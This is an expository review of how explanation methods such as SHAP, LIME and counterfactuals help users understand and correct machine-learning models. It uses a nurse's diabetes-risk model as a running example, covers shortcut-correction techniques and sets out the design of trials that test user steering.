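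The theorems also need two assumptions. The first is that the feature in question varies continuously around the patient's value and that the comparison group includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to include models that combine the behaviour in question near the patient with any simple piecewise linear course elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this second requirement.

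Under these assumptions, the family contains a model for every combination of attribution and behaviour near the patient. Suppose glucose is the only input, and two networks each give the patient an output of 1 and have an average output of 0.5. Glucose then gets an attribution of 0.5 in both. Yet near the patient's value of 120, the output may rise with glucose in one network and fall in the other. The attribution depends on the average output, which includes outputs for people whose glucose is far from 120. A flexible model can have almost any outputs for those people without changing its outputs near the patient.

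Now suppose the nurse must decide from the attributions alone whether the risk rises or falls with glucose near this patient. Call her specificity the lowest probability, over all the models in which it rises, that she correctly answers "rises", and her sensitivity the lowest probability, over all the models in which it falls, that she correctly answers "falls". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

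$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. A rule that is right at least 80% of the time when the risk falls can't guarantee being right more than 20% of the time when the risk rises. The same limit applies to judging whether the output depends on a feature at all, which she would need to know to check a suspected shortcut.

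The theorems do not cover the nurse's small model, because linear models are not a rich enough family. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the proofs extend to features with more than a few distinct values, which still excludes a yes-or-no field such as the clinic. If the hospital replaced the formula with a neural network, the theorems would normally cover its scores for glucose and BMI.

The limit describes the worst case, and training may never produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases and trained models. For a very simple family of curves, they calculated that, under certain conditions, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction in at least a quarter of cases. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing, both at finding the direction in which a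 feature pushed the output and at finding which features the output was sensitive to. Methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the case, such as LIME, could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method they tried was about as good as guessing.

Their practical advice is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times on changed inputs. This suits the nurse well, because if she wants to know whether the clinic matters, software can switch the clinic field on a few hundred past records and show her how the outputs change. Each switch is a counterfactual test that produces a real output of the model rather than a score derived from one.

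### What people learn from explanations

A nurse who understood her model could predict its output for new patients and find a change to the inputs that would alter it. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly with members of the public and simple tasks.

In an early comparison, *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months. One group of 100 got no explanation. Another saw a complete points table from a simple, transparent model. The other two groups saw explanations of a neural network, either Shapley attributions or counterfactuals for the amount and duration of the loan. Everyone then answered two questions of each type, so the maximum score in each column is 2.

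| Explanation | Which way an input counted | How to change the application | What other changes would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points table | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactual | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

The results fit the arithmetic of the nurse's model fairly well. People with Shapley attributions were best at telling which inputs had counted against them, but hardly better than the group without an explanation at choosing a change. They still rated their ability to choose one higher, at 4.46 out of 7 against that group's 3.97. People with counterfactuals knew much better what to change, but did significantly worse than the group without an explanation on inputs the counterfactuals had not mentioned. John-Mathews suspects that the counterfactuals drew their attention away from the other inputs.

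These were preliminary results from a single loan application. One of the right answers was to ask for 3,500 euros instead of 1,500, which few people would guess without help. The points table also contained far more information than the other explanations, so its better results may have little to do with its form. An experiment on steering, described later, avoided this problem by giving each interface the same information.

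Counterfactuals did a little better in *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022). Its 127 participants learned about an app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. After each of 40 practice cases, one group read a counterfactual (e.g. John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4), another read a cause (e.g. John was over the limit because he drank 4 units), and a control group read only the result. Everyone then predicted the app's decision in 40 new cases without any explanations. Across the practice and new cases, accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causes and 59.0% in the control group. Only the difference between counterfactuals and the control group was significant.

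The kind of feature mattered more. With practice, participants got better at predicting from a person's sex and from whether the stomach was full or empty, but not from weight, drinking time or the number of units. Warren and colleagues suspect this is because some features had many more values than others. In their material, drinking time had 60 values and sex had two. On this evidence, the nurse would probably find it easier to learn how the model uses the clinic than how it uses glucose.

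A counterfactual can also give a range of values instead of a single point. For example, the model would not flag the nurse's patient if her glucose were anywhere from 98 to 106 and her BMI anywhere from 28 to 30. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested such intervals with 236 people who estimated the prices of Dutch houses. Each person saw either no explanation, SHAP scores, single counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. In the first 20 trials, participants saw the AI's estimate and any explanation before they guessed the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.079 for single counterfactuals and 0.163 for SHAP scores). The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the study does not show that intervals are better than single points.

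Röber and colleagues interpret the result as better understanding of the model. But participants in those trials could see the AI's estimate, so they could also improve their guesses by staying closer to it. In the next 20 trials they had to predict the AI's estimate themselves, and no group did significantly better than another. In a final part, people chose between the AI's estimate and their own. When all the information about the house was visible, the interval group chose the AI's estimate more often than the group without explanations. The researchers never varied the AI's accuracy, so the study can't show whether this extra reliance was justified. For steering, the prediction result matters most, because a user who can't predict a model will struggle to foresee what an edit will do.

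In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) set a task closer to steering. They trained neural networks to judge the quality of wines and to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, from six inputs each. Some of their 340 participants saw a list of weights, which they could multiply by the inputs and add up as in the nurse's formula. Others saw rules arranged as a decision tree, and a third group saw a mixture. The weights and rules came from simpler models that imitated the network and matched its output in 90% of the cases that participants saw.

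Participants first predicted the network's output in 40 cases, each with two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. With the rules on the screen, they were right 74.8% of the time for wine and 78.7% for mushrooms. When the researchers hid the rules, accuracy fell to 63.9% for both. The weights were easier to remember, and hiding them made no significant difference. For mushrooms, however, people with the weights on the screen were right only 65.6% of the time, probably in part because edibility depends less linearly on the inputs.

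In another 40 cases, participants had to choose one input and change it as little as possible to flip the network's output. For wine, they succeeded in 43.6% of cases with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant. Any change that flipped the output counted as a success, regardless of its size, yet even the group with weights failed in most wine cases. Rawshan and colleagues had also already excluded 300 people who failed questions about the interface and the explanations, so the participants were a selected group.

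In a preliminary study with 24 students, some solved the task by dividing the distance to the boundary by a weight, as one would for the nurse's patient. With a black-box system, that calculation finds the simpler model's boundary, which may differ from the network's. Rawshan and colleagues built a simulation of their participants, which succeeded more often when it moved the inputs further past the calculated boundary. A nurse relying on an approximate explanation should also leave a margin or, better, run the changed record through the real model.

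None of these experiments involved specialists in the subject, and none let participants change the model. The effect on the accuracy of people's predictions also varied widely. In the loan study alone, it ranged from a loss of 11 percentage points with counterfactuals to a gain of 22 with the points table, both on questions about other changes to the application. People tended to predict best when the question matched the information they had been given.

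### Matching the explanation to the correction

The nurse should therefore start with the correction she has in mind and choose the explanation relevant to it. The pairings below follow from the arithmetic and the experiments, but none of those experiments tested them as a procedure.

| Intended correction | Explanation to start with | Check before editing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using an input | Attributions for many patients | Switch the input on past records and see which flags change |
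| Make an input count for more or less | Weights or a points table, if they describe the model well | Vary that input alone and follow the output |
| Move the threshold | Interval counterfactuals for patients near the boundary | List the patients who would gain or lose a flag |
| Treat one kind of patient differently | Rules, with several different counterfactuals for such patients | Run the model on similar patients outside the group |

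Attributions help the nurse decide whether to remove an input because they can reveal a suspicious field even in patients whose flags don't depend on it. They can't show how many flags depend on that field, so she also needs the switch. When she is setting a threshold, the weight of each input matters less than how narrowly the model flagged someone, which a counterfactual shows directly. If she wants an exception for one kind of patient, a single list of weights is a poor guide because it describes the same treatment for everyone.

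The nurse wants to remove the clinic from the model. She would look at attributions for a few dozen patients, using averages from the whole hospital rather than the clinic alone. For most of the clinic's patients, the clinic would be among the highest attributions. She would then switch the field from 1 to 0 on last month's records. In the small model, every patient from the clinic with a z between 0 and 1.2 would lose her flag, and the clinic's other patients would keep their results. This would give the nurse a list of the patients whose results she means to change, which she would need to judge whether the retrained model did what she wanted. It would not show whether a larger model could also detect the clinic from its laboratory results.

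## Turning a user's correction into a changed model

The nurse now knows that the clinic's name adds 1.2 to z, and she wants the model to ignore it. Her software has to change the model's parameters to do that. Developers can implement this in at least five ways, and their choice can determine which patients the same correction affects.

| Route | What the nurse supplies | What the software needs | When the model changes |
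|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a weight | A new value | The model's weights, or control over its inputs | At once |
| Penalise a feature | A mark on the feature | Training data and the model's internals | After retraining |
| Add counterexamples | A mark on the feature in particular cases | Training data and a way to retrain | After retraining, usually over several rounds |
| Correct a counterfactual | A verdict on a changed record | Training data, a way to retrain and a counterfactual search | After retraining, usually over several rounds |
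| Repair the data | Records to drop, relabel or count differently | Training data that show each patient's clinic | After retraining, or much later if the hospital must collect new records |

### Editing a weight

In the small model, a developer can let the nurse set the clinic's weight to 0. Her patient's z then drops from 0.6 to −0.6 and the flag disappears. EluciDebug, a tool for sorting messages by topic, similarly let users adjust the weights of words. A neural network has no single weight for the clinic, but the software can get the same effect by entering 0 in the clinic field for everyone. Activation steering is a more ambitious direct edit that changes a network's internal values while it runs.

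The edit lowers z by 1.2 for every patient from that clinic, and some of those who lose their flags are ill. If the old model's risks matched the actual rates of diabetes, about 65 of every 100 patients like hers have the disease, and all 65 lose their flags. If the clinic has no bearing on diabetes and the new risk of 35% is right, 35 of every 100 are still ill and unflagged, though this is due more to the threshold than to the edit.

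The average z for the whole hospital also falls, from −0.96 to −1.26, because z fell by 1.2 for a quarter of the patients. A developer could restore the average by adding 0.3 to everyone's z. The nurse's patient would then have a z of −0.3 and still no flag, but patients from other clinics whose z was between −0.3 and 0 would gain one. The nurse asked only that the clinic not count, which doesn't determine how many patients the model should flag.

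A direct edit is at least easy to undo, since the developer only has to put the 1.2 back. The other routes retrain the model, which can change all of its weights.

### Penalising reliance on a feature

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term to the loss that grows when the model relies on something a person has marked as irrelevant:

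$$L = -\sum_n \log p_n \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d A_{nd}\, s_{nd}^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

For the nurse, n stands for a patient and d for a feature, such as glucose or the clinic.

The first term rewards the model for giving a high probability, p, to the patient's true answer, which is either diabetes or no diabetes. If the nurse's patient has diabetes, p is 0.65, and the patient adds −log 0.65, or about 0.43, to the loss. A higher p would add less.

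The middle term contains the correction. A is 1 where the user has marked feature d as irrelevant for patient n and 0 otherwise, so unmarked features add no penalty. The s after it is a slope, which measures how fast the sum of the logarithms of the model's probabilities for all possible answers changes as the feature changes. Squaring it makes rises and falls count equally. For the nurse's patient, the slope for the clinic is 1.2 × (1 − 2 × 0.646), or about −0.35, and its square is 0.12. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking the clinic's weight.

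The last term adds up the squares of all the parameters θ. It is a standard way to keep them small, so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in the data.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms. Ross and colleagues advise raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large, which for this patient alone would mean a value just under 4. They used 1,000 in most of their own experiments. If λ₁ is far too high, training gives too little weight to right answers, and the model does no better than guessing. Ross and colleagues also advise against choosing λ₁ by accuracy on held-back records, because those records may contain the same shortcut as the training data.

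In one experiment, researchers put a grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly but only 55% of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. They knew exactly what to mark because they had placed the squares themselves.

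Ross and colleagues prefer penalizing a feature to deleting it because people's marks may be imprecise. The penalty lets the model keep some of the weight it gives the clinic if the data support it strongly enough, which protects the nurse if she is partly wrong. But even if she is right, she can't assume that the penalty has removed the clinic's influence.

The penalty can also miss the influence of a field like the clinic. It measures the slope at the patient's actual value, which for the clinic is always 0 or 1. A flexible network could be flat at both values and jump between them, so the penalty would be zero even though the clinic still determined who got a flag. *Right for Better Reasons* raises a related objection, that slopes of this kind only approximate the model's decision boundary. With two possible answers, the slope in the formula is also zero for any patient whose risk is exactly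 50%, however much the clinic counts. This does little harm in the small model, because other patients share the same weight. In a flexible network, the penalty would be weakest near the threshold, where it is most needed.

Users also cannot reverse a feature's effect by marking it. Ross and colleagues cite a model for pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. A penalty would push the effect of asthma towards zero, but doctors would want the model to predict a higher risk for patients with asthma. Ross and colleagues leave such corrections to future work.

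### Adding counterexamples

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed CAIPI, a form of explanatory interactive learning, in which a person corrects the model's explanations as well as its outputs. CAIPI needs no access to the model's internals.

CAIPI picks a record the model is likely to learn a lot from, and shows the user the model's answer with an explanation from LIME. If the answer is wrong, the user corrects it. If the answer is right but the explanation relies on an irrelevant feature, the user marks that feature. CAIPI then makes copies of the record with other values for the marked feature, gives them the original label, adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

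Suppose the nurse's patient turns out to have diabetes. The model flagged her correctly, but the nurse marks the clinic as irrelevant. The new copy has a glucose of 120, a BMI of 30, a clinic field of 0 and the label "diabetes". In the small model, the z values of the original and the copy differ by exactly the clinic's weight. Since both have the same label, training on them tends to make that weight smaller.

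The result depends heavily on which records the software copies. Suppose the training data contain 200 patients with the same glucose and BMI as the nurse's patient. Of the 100 from the clinic, 65 have diabetes, and of the 100 from elsewhere, 35 do. If the software copies each clinic record once with the field set to 0, 100 of the 200 records now marked as from elsewhere are diabetes cases. The model learns a risk of 50% for those patients and still gives 65% to the clinic's, so the gap in z shrinks by only half. With three copies of each clinic record, the risk for patients from elsewhere rises to 57.5%, and the model now flags them as well as the nurse's patient.

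The nurse wanted fewer flags at the clinic but got more flags everywhere else. To give both groups the same risk of 50%, the software would also have to copy the records from elsewhere and set the clinic field to 1 in the copies.

Teso and Kersting tested the method's effect on models by using a program to simulate users' corrections. They added a corner patch to each of 70,000 pictures of clothing, and the patch revealed the type of garment in training but not in the test. They assumed that the corrections were correct and complete, so the program marked every misleading pixel and no useful ones.

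| Correction | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| 1 counterexample per training picture | 82% |
| 3 per picture | 85% |
| 5 per picture | 85% |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 85% |

The counterexamples worked about as well as the penalty here, but the program corrected every training picture. A nurse could match that only if the software applied one of her marks to all the records. Teso and Kersting accept that real corrections may be incomplete or wrong, especially from non-experts, and suggest giving the copies less weight in such cases.

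In another simulation, the effect of corrections depended heavily on the type of model. The task had two possible rules, and the corrections were meant to push the model towards one of them. They had little effect on a standard classifier that spreads its weight over many features, but a similar classifier that favours a few features moved clearly towards the chosen rule. The nurse's correction could likewise be clear and still have little effect if the model spreads its weight over many features.

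### Correcting a counterfactual

Some faults are hard to mark on a heatmap. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that distinguished two stages of follicle in tissue from rats' ovaries. Pathologists tell these stages apart by looking for additional layers of cells around the egg. The model was very accurate, but attribution heatmaps showed that it wasn't using those layers. They didn't reveal what it used instead. When the researchers generated counterfactuals, the follicles got bigger or smaller, which showed that the model relied on size. Size usually goes with the stage but doesn't define it. An expert can't easily mark size on a heatmap because it isn't a particular group of pixels.

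In their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, the person gives a verdict instead of a mark. A search program changes a case until the model's answer flips, and a "teacher" then says whether the change should have flipped it. The changed case goes into the training data with the new label if the teacher says yes, or the original label if the teacher says no. The model is then retrained, and the process repeats.

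Suppose the nurse's patient has diabetes, and the screen shows a copy of the patient's record with only the clinic changed. The model doesn't flag the copy. The nurse says that changing the clinic should not alter the output, so the copy goes into the training data with the label "diabetes". CAIPI would have produced exactly the same record. If the screen instead showed a copy with the patient's glucose changed to 107, the nurse might accept that this change alters the output, and that copy would get the label "no diabetes".

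She can only reject a counterfactual that she sees. A search that measures distance in the usual way would show her the glucose change but never the clinic change. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, found that whether the method worked could depend on the search program. Their task was to find cancer in tissue images, and in the training data cancer was strongly linked to the hospital that supplied the image. They averaged accuracy equally over the four combinations of cancer and hospital, so that rare combinations counted as much as common ones. The uncorrected network scored 55.3%, little better than guessing. The method raised this to 78.7% with the best search program, but with three others the scores were 55.3%, 50.8% and 48.4%.

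This is close to the nurse's problem, and the improvement is large. A method that penalised reliance on the hospital did slightly better, at 81.3%, but the researchers had to specify which images carried the misleading link. Counterfactual knowledge distillation didn't need that information, but it did need good verdicts. In this experiment they came from an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the false link. According to the 2023 paper, a hospital that had such data should simply train its model on them.

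A single verdict can also be too crude when a record contains more than one change. Cases right at the boundary teach the model little, so in 2023 Bender and colleagues had the search continue until the model was 80% sure of the new answer. For the nurse's patient, that means a z of about −1.4. Changing the clinic gets her only to −0.6, so the search would also have to lower her glucose by 16 points. The nurse would then have to give one verdict on both the clinic change, which shouldn't matter, and the glucose change, which should. If she rejects the record, the model also learns that a patient with a glucose of 104 has diabetes.

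### Repairing the training data

A developer can also change the records instead of the training method. In the group of 200 patients above, diabetes is more common at the clinic than elsewhere. If the developer makes each of the clinic's 35 healthy patients count about 1.9 times as much as an ill one, and does the reverse for patients from elsewhere, the clinic no longer predicts diabetes in that group. This kind of reweighting raised the score on the hospital images from 55.3% to about 72%.

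Reweighting works less well when the misleading link is nearly perfect. If 98 of the clinic's 100 patients had diabetes, each of the two healthy patients would have to count as much as 49 patients with diabetes, and the model would learn whatever was peculiar to those two people. Bender and colleagues add that somebody first has to know which groups to balance, and that correcting for several misleading features at once splits the data into even smaller groups. On a very simple task with a strong misleading link, one reweighting method raised accuracy only from 51.1% to 52.1%.

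Dropping the clinic's records would remove the shortcut, but also a quarter of the data, including many of the people with diabetes. Collecting more records from other clinics is safer but could take months.

Sometimes the labels are wrong. Suppose this clinic tests everyone for diabetes, while the others test only people with symptoms. Some patients at the other clinics would then have undiagnosed diabetes and be labeled healthy in the training data. The clinic field would help the model predict who gets diagnosed rather than who is ill. If the nurse deleted the field, the false labels would remain. The hospital would need to test a sample of patients from the other clinics and correct their records.

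### When another feature takes over

Any correction that retrains the model could let the clinic's influence return through another field. Suppose the records also show which laboratory analysed each patient's blood. Laboratory B analysed the blood of 90 of the 100 patients from the clinic and 30 of the 300 patients from elsewhere. The old model gave the laboratory no weight because the laboratory added no useful information beyond what the clinic field provided.

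The nurse deletes the clinic field and the hospital retrains the model. Three quarters of Laboratory B's patients come from the clinic, so the laboratory is now a good clue to where a patient came from. Assuming that glucose and BMI don't help identify the clinic's patients, the results for patients with a glucose of 120 and a BMI of 30 would be roughly as follows.

| Patient | Old z | New z |
|---|---|---|
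| From the clinic, Laboratory B | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| From the clinic, another laboratory | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| From elsewhere, Laboratory B | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| From elsewhere, another laboratory | −0.60 | −0.56 |

Nine out of ten of these patients from the clinic keep their flags. Patients from elsewhere whose blood happened to go to Laboratory B now get flags too. The nurse can't detect this by switching the clinic field on past records, because the field is gone.

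Ross and colleagues produced the same effect on purpose. They made small coloured images in two classes. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could sort the images perfectly by either rule, and it always learned the one about the corners. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top row. With weaker penalties or fewer marked images, it used a mixture of both. It fell back to guessing only when they blocked both rules.

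Setting the clinic's weight to 0 by hand avoids the switch, because the other weights stay where they are. But it removes all of the influence only if the clinic field had all of it. If every patient from the clinic used Laboratory B and nobody else did, the two fields would be identical. The last term of Ross and colleagues' loss would then be smaller with the weight split evenly between them (0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72) than with all of it on the clinic (1.2² = 1.44). With an even split, the nurse's edit would remove only half of the influence.

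Counterexamples can make the model rely more on the substitute. A copy that changes the clinic but keeps Laboratory B trains the model to associate Laboratory B with diabetes regardless of the clinic. The software should therefore vary both fields together, which requires someone to know that they are linked.

Ross and colleagues suggest a way to find such substitutes without knowing them in advance. The software trains a model, marks the features that model relied on most, trains another model that avoids them, and repeats this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among the models. The nurse might see from the explanations that the first model relied most on the clinic and the second on the laboratory, and reject both models.

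Marking a feature as irrelevant wouldn't help if the model needs that feature and can also use it to infer the patient's clinic. If Laboratory B's machine reads glucose slightly too high, then glucose readings partly indicate where the patient came from, but the nurse can't reasonably mark glucose as irrelevant to diabetes. The hospital would do better to correct the laboratory's readings before it trains the model.

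### From simulated users to real ones

Programs supplied the corrections in most of these experiments. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) came closer to real use by taking the correction from a plant physiologist. They imaged discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus, lying on a nutrient jelly. One network used hyperspectral images, which cover many more wavelengths than a colour photograph, and distinguished infected from healthy leaves with 99% accuracy. But its explanations showed that it recognised the infected ones by the jelly.

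The physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers encoded this judgment as a mask for each image and retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty. The network then relied on the leaves, and its accuracy fell to 95%. The researchers had no test images without the misleading clue, so they replaced the background in the existing ones. When they filled it with the average values of the whole image, the original network's accuracy dropped to 50%, the level of guessing, while the corrected network scored 82%. When they used average values from the background, the original scored 81% and the corrected network 87%.

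A hospital that judged this correction by its usual accuracy figures would have rejected it, because it would have seen only a drop of four percentage points. The nurse should expect accuracy to fall too if her correction works, because the clinic's name helps predict the labels in the hospital's own records.

The same correction worked less well with ordinary colour photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the network still relied on the background to some extent under every setting the researchers tried. They attribute this to the photographs containing less information about the leaf tissue. About half of the infected leaves had no visible spots, so the network had little besides the background to use. If glucose and BMI were poor predictors of diabetes, it would be just as hard to stop the nurse's model from relying on the clinic.

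The physiologist made one decision that applied to every image, and the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction. Their study therefore shows that an expert's rule can improve a network, but it does not test whether experts can give good corrections case by case.

The two questionnaires accompanying this research do not answer that question. Teso and Kersting showed 17 undergraduates from a deep learning course how a system learned to classify tiny black-and-white images. Each student saw the same sequence of answers three times: without explanations, with explanations that came to match the correct rule, and with explanations that never did.

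| Students who answered yes | No explanations | Explanations became correct | Explanations stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learned to classify correctly | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| It learned the correct rule | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| I want to check it on 10 more images | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The students only watched as an annotator gave the system the right labels but never corrected an explanation. The questionnaire measured what the students believed about the system, and their beliefs changed a great deal even though the system's answers were the same in each sequence they saw. Schramowski and colleagues ran a similar study with 106 people, each of whom saw only one version. Wrong explanations lowered their trust even when the predictions were right. A user who distrusts a model for good reason may be more likely to correct it, but participants in both studies had no way to do so.

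In one of the experiments that Bender and colleagues published in 2025, a human teacher corrected the model. The network was supposed to judge the brightness of a square on a plain background but had learned to rely on the background. The teacher looked at pairs of original and changed images and accepted or rejected each change. One round of this improved the network, though not quite as much as the oracle did. Random verdicts reduced the network's accuracy to chance, so the improvement must have come from the teacher's verdicts and not just from the extra images.

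Judging whether a changed patient record should still count as high-risk is much harder than seeing whether a square has become brighter, and the random teacher shows how much damage bad verdicts can do. In the 2023 study of follicles, the researchers gave the feedback themselves, over three rounds of 100 counterfactuals. Afterwards the counterfactuals changed the cell layers instead of the size, but the researchers had no independent test data to measure the improvement. EluciDebug and EXMOS went further because their users changed the models themselves.

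### Editing an explanation in Rhino-Cyt

In the new Rhino-Cyt interface, a doctor edits the sentence that justifies a cell's classification instead of marking features or judging altered images. This is probably the most natural way for a specialist to explain a mistake, but the hardest for the software to use, because a sentence can be translated into changes to a neural network in many ways.

Esposito and colleagues do not specify how the software should do this. They mention online learning, which updates a model as new examples arrive, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. They say the software can update the model immediately if the explanation corresponds directly to the model's reasoning, as in a decision tree. For a deep network, the software would turn the feedback into more training data, much as CAIPI does.

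A doctor's edit could affect the next cell on the slide if the model is a decision tree, but with a deep network it might have no noticeable effect until the system had collected many similar edits. Esposito and colleagues don't make clear which the doctor should expect. They promise "direct, real-time adaptation" in their summary of the interface, but when they compare it with other approaches, they describe its effect on the model as indirect and gradual.

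It is also unclear which model the edit changes. In their description of the workflow, the system logs the doctor's edits and updates its "explanation model". If the part that writes the justifications is separate from the part that classifies the cells, an edit could improve the text without changing the classifications. Suppose the nurse had an interface like this and deleted "referred by the clinic" from a justification. The system might stop mentioning the clinic and still add 1.2 to z for each of its patients. She would then be worse off, because she could no longer see the fault in the explanation.

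An earlier prototype avoided some of this uncertainty. In *A Human–AI interaction paradigm and its application to rhinocytology*, Desolda, Dimauro and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to extract features from the images and a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to produce explanations from those features. Doctors could also start a simple retraining themselves. To test the prototype, the researchers asked specialists in nasal cytology to compare two versions of the program while thinking aloud. But the prototype predates the editable explanations, so the test can't show what happens when a doctor rewrites one.

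No one seems to have evaluated the editing interface since. Esposito and Buono (2026) still describe most explanations in medical AI as something clinicians can view but not act on. Rhino-Cyt's developers could run a fairly simple first check by editing one justification, letting the system update itself, and rerunning it on slides it had already classified to see which cells changed type.

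## Designing a test of whether users can steer

A hospital that wants to know whether its nurses can steer the diabetes model needs a trial in which they say what they want to change before they change it. Rhino-Cyt's developers could rerun old slides after a doctor makes one edit, but this would show only that the edit had some effect, not that it had the effect the doctor wanted or that other doctors could do the same.

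### Choosing a realistic goal

Mansi and colleagues meant their catalogue of 60 actions for planning evaluations. Developers choose the action they expect an explanation to support, then check whether users take it. Thirty of the actions are changes of mind, 17 happen outside the system, and only 13 are things people do with the system itself. Five of these come close to steering.

| Action in the catalogue | The nurse's version | Does it steer the model? |
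|---|---|---|
| Modify algorithm operation | Stop the clinic from affecting scores | Yes |
| Correct information or data | Fix a mistyped blood glucose | Only if the model later trains on the record |
| Input new data | Add test results from other clinics | Only if the model later trains on them |
| Edit an AI response | Reword the risk summary for one patient | No |
| Request system support | Report the clinic field to technical staff | Only if the staff change the model |

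The obvious goal for a trial is for users to change the way the model works, which Mansi and colleagues define as including changes to its input data and to settings such as the weights of variables. Their participants connected such changes with information about how the model works, how to get help or give feedback, and what the consequences might be for themselves. An interface that shows only attributions leaves most of this out. A nurse using one might understand the list of factors but still fail because she doesn't know what happens to her correction.

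She may also give up if the change takes too long. One teacher would have lost faith in a system that took a semester to act on a reported error, and one doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within 20 minutes. The trial should make users wait as long as the real system would.

In the interviews, changes of mind came up 2,190 times, actions outside the system 270 times and interactions with it only 200 times. Nurses in the trial should therefore be free to leave the model alone or call technical staff, and the researchers should record how often they do each. The interviewees also didn't distinguish between the model, its explanations and the rest of the interface. A nurse asked whether "the system" has changed may be thinking of the explanation, so the researchers should ask about particular patients' flags.

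The catalogue comes from 14 people who talked through a mock-up that did not respond to clicks. It is a good source of goals, but it can't show which ones people would achieve.

### Running the trial

The hospital could proceed as follows.

1. Each nurse writes down the change she wants, and why, before she touches the controls. For example, two patients with the same measurements should get the same score, whichever clinic sent them.
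2. The researchers turn her goal into two lists of past patients, those whose flags should change and those whose flags should stay as they are. They lock both lists.
3. They assign the nurses at random to different versions of the interface, each with its own copy of the model.
4. Each nurse steers for a fixed time and then chooses her final version.
5. Before she sees any results from the lists, she predicts what they will be.
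6. The researchers run her final model on the lists, and do the same with a model that they retrained without her edit.
7. They retrain her model on later records and measure again. Finally, they undo her edit.

The order of the first two steps matters because a nurse who sees the results first can call almost any change intended. Drawing up the lists also shows which decisions her goal leaves open. For example, if the clinic's weight falls to 0 and the hospital's average score is then restored, some patients from other clinics would gain a flag. They would belong on the first list only if the nurse had agreed to this. If she has no view about certain patients, the researchers should leave them off both lists and report them separately. For a vaguer goal, such as taking high blood pressure more seriously, software can't produce the lists, so independent clinicians would have to sort the records.

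The patients on the lists must come from records that the nurse cannot edit and the model never trains on. If she could delete records, she could raise the measured accuracy without changing the model. For example, a model that is right about 160 of 200 patients has an accuracy of 80%. If she deletes 20 patients it gets wrong, its accuracy on the remaining 180 is 89%.

Each user has to choose a final version because the best of several attempts is partly luck. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had language models stand in for users, gave each five attempts to improve a classifier and scored only the best one. Counting the best attempt treats all explanations alike, but it makes each look better than a single choice would. If a useless edit has a 10% chance of looking like a success, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent useless edits will.

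### Measuring what changed

The intended effect is the share of cases the user meant to change that changed as she intended. A side effect is a change in a case she did not mean to change. In the following invented example, one nurse's lists contain 40 patients who should lose their flags and 160 whose flag status should not change.

| | Changed after steering | Changed after retraining alone | Difference |
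|---|---|---|---|
| 40 patients meant to change | 30 (75%) | 6 (15%) | 60 percentage points |
| 160 patients meant to stay the same | 8 (5%) | 7 (4.4%) | 0.6 percentage points |

Some results change after any retraining, because training involves chance and the hospital may have added new records. Patients close to the threshold are the most likely to gain or lose a flag this way. Six of the removed flags would have disappeared without the nurse's edit, so its net intended effect is 60 percentage points instead of 75. There were eight unintended changes after her edit, but retraining alone produced seven, so the edit added almost no side effects.

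In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for language models that rewrite texts. They treat a request as a direction in a space whose axes are measurable properties, such as length and reading difficulty. They call it miscalibration when the text moves too far or not far enough in that direction, and a side effect when it moves at right angles to it.

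The same method can reveal faults in scores that a count of flags might miss. When the laboratory took over from the deleted clinic field, the clinic's effect on z fell from 1.2 to 0, exactly as the nurse had asked, so there was no miscalibration. But the laboratory's effect rose from 0 to 0.86. Compared with the total movement, the sideways part was

$$\frac{0.86}{\sqrt{1.2^2 + 0.86^2}} \approx 0.58$$

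A researcher who checked only the clinic would have recorded a perfect result.

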